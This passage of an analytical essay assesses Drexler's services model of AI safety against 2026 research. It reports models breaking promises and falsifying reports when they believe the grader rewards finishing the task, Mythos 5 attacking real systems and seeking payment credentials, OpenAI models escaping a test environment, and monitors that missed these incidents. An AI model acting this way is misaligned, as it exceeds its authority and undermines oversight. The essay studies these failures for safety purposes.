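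It is also unclear whether optimisation caused the problem. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The behaviour did not become more common during the reinforcement learning that Anthropic examined. More alignment training reduced it, which fits Drexler's view that developers can train for restraint as well as success. However, Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

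Drexler's argument also overlooks how optimisation can strengthen a trait that does nothing for the task. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait $z$ changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w$ is reproductive success or, in training, how strongly the reward reinforces an attempt. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts show some trait, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the trait's share rises from 20% to about 27% in one step, even if it contributed nothing to the success.

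*Trait Hitchhiking* tests this in a toy system where reward depends on a hidden quality of each action and the trait only correlates with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. Training could not create the trait if no action showed it initially. Drexler's race car loses its passenger seats because they add weight, but a trait that barely hurts performance and tends to accompany success can survive the same process and become more common.

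### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Seeking reward is one trait that should accompany success on almost every training task. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, but it might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that.

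Another section of Drexler's report is titled "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Part of his point was that the training process, which hands out rewards, is distinct from the model it produces. That distinction is sound, but the safety argument also requires that the finished model not pursue reward. Drexler ended the section by warning that systems driven by reinforcement learning remain potentially dangerous.

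A model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about their grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and measured

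$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often behaviour $f$ appears when the model believes the grader $G$ prefers it and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. The researchers needed the second authority because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users share the grader's taste. They instilled the beliefs through training rather than the prompt because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

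They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
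|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Learning instead that the grader rewarded honesty made the model honest. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports.

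Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed little. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and the method identified the right authority every time in a set of short programming tasks. In a model that another group had trained to cheat on tests, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

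These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models that seek reward, but not that it usually does. They come from unreleased versions of one model, mostly on coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. At least one attempt to reproduce the effect, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find it. In December, it applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. As a course project, it carries less weight than the original study, but it is a reason to be cautious about generalising from o3.

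The variety of training may explain some of the difference between models. A trick that works in one training environment gets reinforcement only there, whereas working out what the grader wants pays off in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy model and finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which corresponds to

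$$D \approx a\,p^{-k}$$

where $p$ is the initial probability of reward-seeking, $D$ is the diversity of training needed for it to win, and $a$ and $k$ are constants. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a more general framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, and seeking reward is one of these.

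If that prediction holds, it partly vindicates Drexler's preference for narrow systems, because training on thousands of tasks encourages a model to develop a general theory of graders much more than training on one task does. The breadth that made general models competitive may also make this form of inner misalignment more likely.

Reward-seeking also weakens the testing that Drexler's services model relied on between building a system and releasing it. A reward-seeking model will try to behave well in the test, and Højmark and colleagues saw models do this in the study's more obvious tests. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave when nobody is grading it.

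### Checkers that make the same mistakes

How well diverse systems can check one another depends on whether they fail independently. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If the second checker misses half of the faults the first misses, 5% get past both.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend, and also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores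 to models similar to themselves. Both studies predate the leading models of 2026, but the trend suggests that those models' errors may be even more correlated.

Copies and adaptations of one model have even more in common. Barnett wrote in 2023 that nearly every AI system would descend from one of a few base models, so a fault in a base model could carry over to everything built on it and spread through the economy. He thought the small number of developers might roughly offset this risk, because a handful would be easier to control than thousands.

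A checker can fail along with the system it is meant to check, as Anthropic found when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the attacks in its incidents. One kind of monitor, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed Mythos 5 because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. A proof checker such as Lean can't be misled this way.

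But another of Anthropic's experiments supports Drexler's view. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the history that led up to them. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. So even an identical model can be a useful check if it has a different role and hasn't spent hours pursuing the goal. Dividing roles can remove errors that come from a model's situation, though probably not errors that come from its weights.

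Drexler also argued that collusion between systems would be "fragile and easily disrupted". Models worked alone in each of Anthropic's four incidents, but many agents took part in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In that incident, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment.

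### Safety from the organisation of roles

Drexler's current argument depends much less on narrow components than his 2019 report did. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares safe AI to the way institutions manage large projects, such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon, that no one person fully understands or controls. Planners propose alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operational units carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change.

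In Drexler's version for AI, several models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans with advice from other models. The work is then split into bounded tasks, each with its own authority and resources, and other systems assess the results. He writes that trustworthiness "emerges from task and governance structures", so no single component has to be reliable. People could use very capable models to improve safety without first proving that they are aligned.

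Several features of current AI systems help with safety. A general model's weights are usually fixed during use, so the version that people tested is the version that does the work, and it can't drift towards a new goal in the middle of a project. Companies can limit its tools, data and time. Systems mostly exchange text and code, which people and programs can inspect.

The incidents also offer some support. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that its new real-time blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as these four. Most of those runs probably gave the model little opportunity to do such damage, but the failures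 Anthropic found all arose from assigned tasks rather than from a model's own plan.

Even so, the incidents weaken one part of Drexler's case. He writes that bounded tasks don't lead systems to seek resources or preserve themselves, because finishing an assignment on time and on budget isn't an open-ended objective. While trying to publish its package, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. The attempt was small and ended when the model found a free alternative. But the exercise had a definite end, so a bounded task can evidently still lead a system to seek resources.

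Drexler's comparison with institutions also leaves out how much they depend on their members' restraint. Most employees wouldn't break into another company just because they found its door unlocked, so their employer doesn't have to foresee every unlocked door. Anthropic similarly writes that Claude should behave well even when the other layers of protection fail.

The organisation of roles also takes a lot of human work to maintain. People have to choose between plans and act on what the monitors report, and human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Ngo's argument about efficiency applies to this structure as much as to any other. A company in a hurry can remove a reviewer, combine two roles or widen an agent's permissions without training anything new.

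Drexler lists remaining risks, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what people wanted), misuse, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues a different goal later. He regards these as "engineering and governance problems" that do not follow inevitably from capability. That may be right, but deceptive alignment is a form of inner misalignment, which his original argument was supposed to avoid. He has moved from giving people a reason not to build a misaligned model to proposing how to contain one.

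### Bounding a general model

People who hope to avoid inner misalignment by design therefore now have to set limits on general models, instead of building the narrow models Drexler described in 2019.

If a model never learned to attack computer networks, that limit holds in every copy and for every user. A general model that has the skill needs limits on its instructions, permissions and network access, and someone has to set these correctly each time the model is used. In Anthropic's tests, one mistaken network setting turned an exercise into an attack on real companies.

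People can easily state which systems a task covers, and this seems to help with models like Opus 4.7 that take into account whether an action is authorised. Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that the most important limits should also be enforced by software that the model can't alter or persuade. The AI Scientist's attempts to extend its own time limit suggest the same on a smaller scale.

Working out what a model has learned to pursue is harder. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing versions of a model for reward-seeking during training, not only after release, because a finished model may have learned to pass the tests. Their method helps, but it doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The second model would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders lost their power over it.

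Narrow models are still an option for some jobs. Protein design already uses them, and a company or government could require them elsewhere if a mistake would do serious damage and a narrow model were good enough. Judging by the six cases, this would usually mean worse results or higher costs, which may be reasonable to accept for a small number of dangerous tasks.

Ngo expected services to be much less likely than unbounded agents to cause a catastrophe. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he concluded, with less confidence than in his other claims, that technical researchers should concentrate on agents. He reasoned that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. This argument treats services and agents as separate objects of study, but they mostly no longer are. The same model can fix a bug in one session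 and run a long, loosely defined project in the next, so research into the goals that model has learned reduces both risks.
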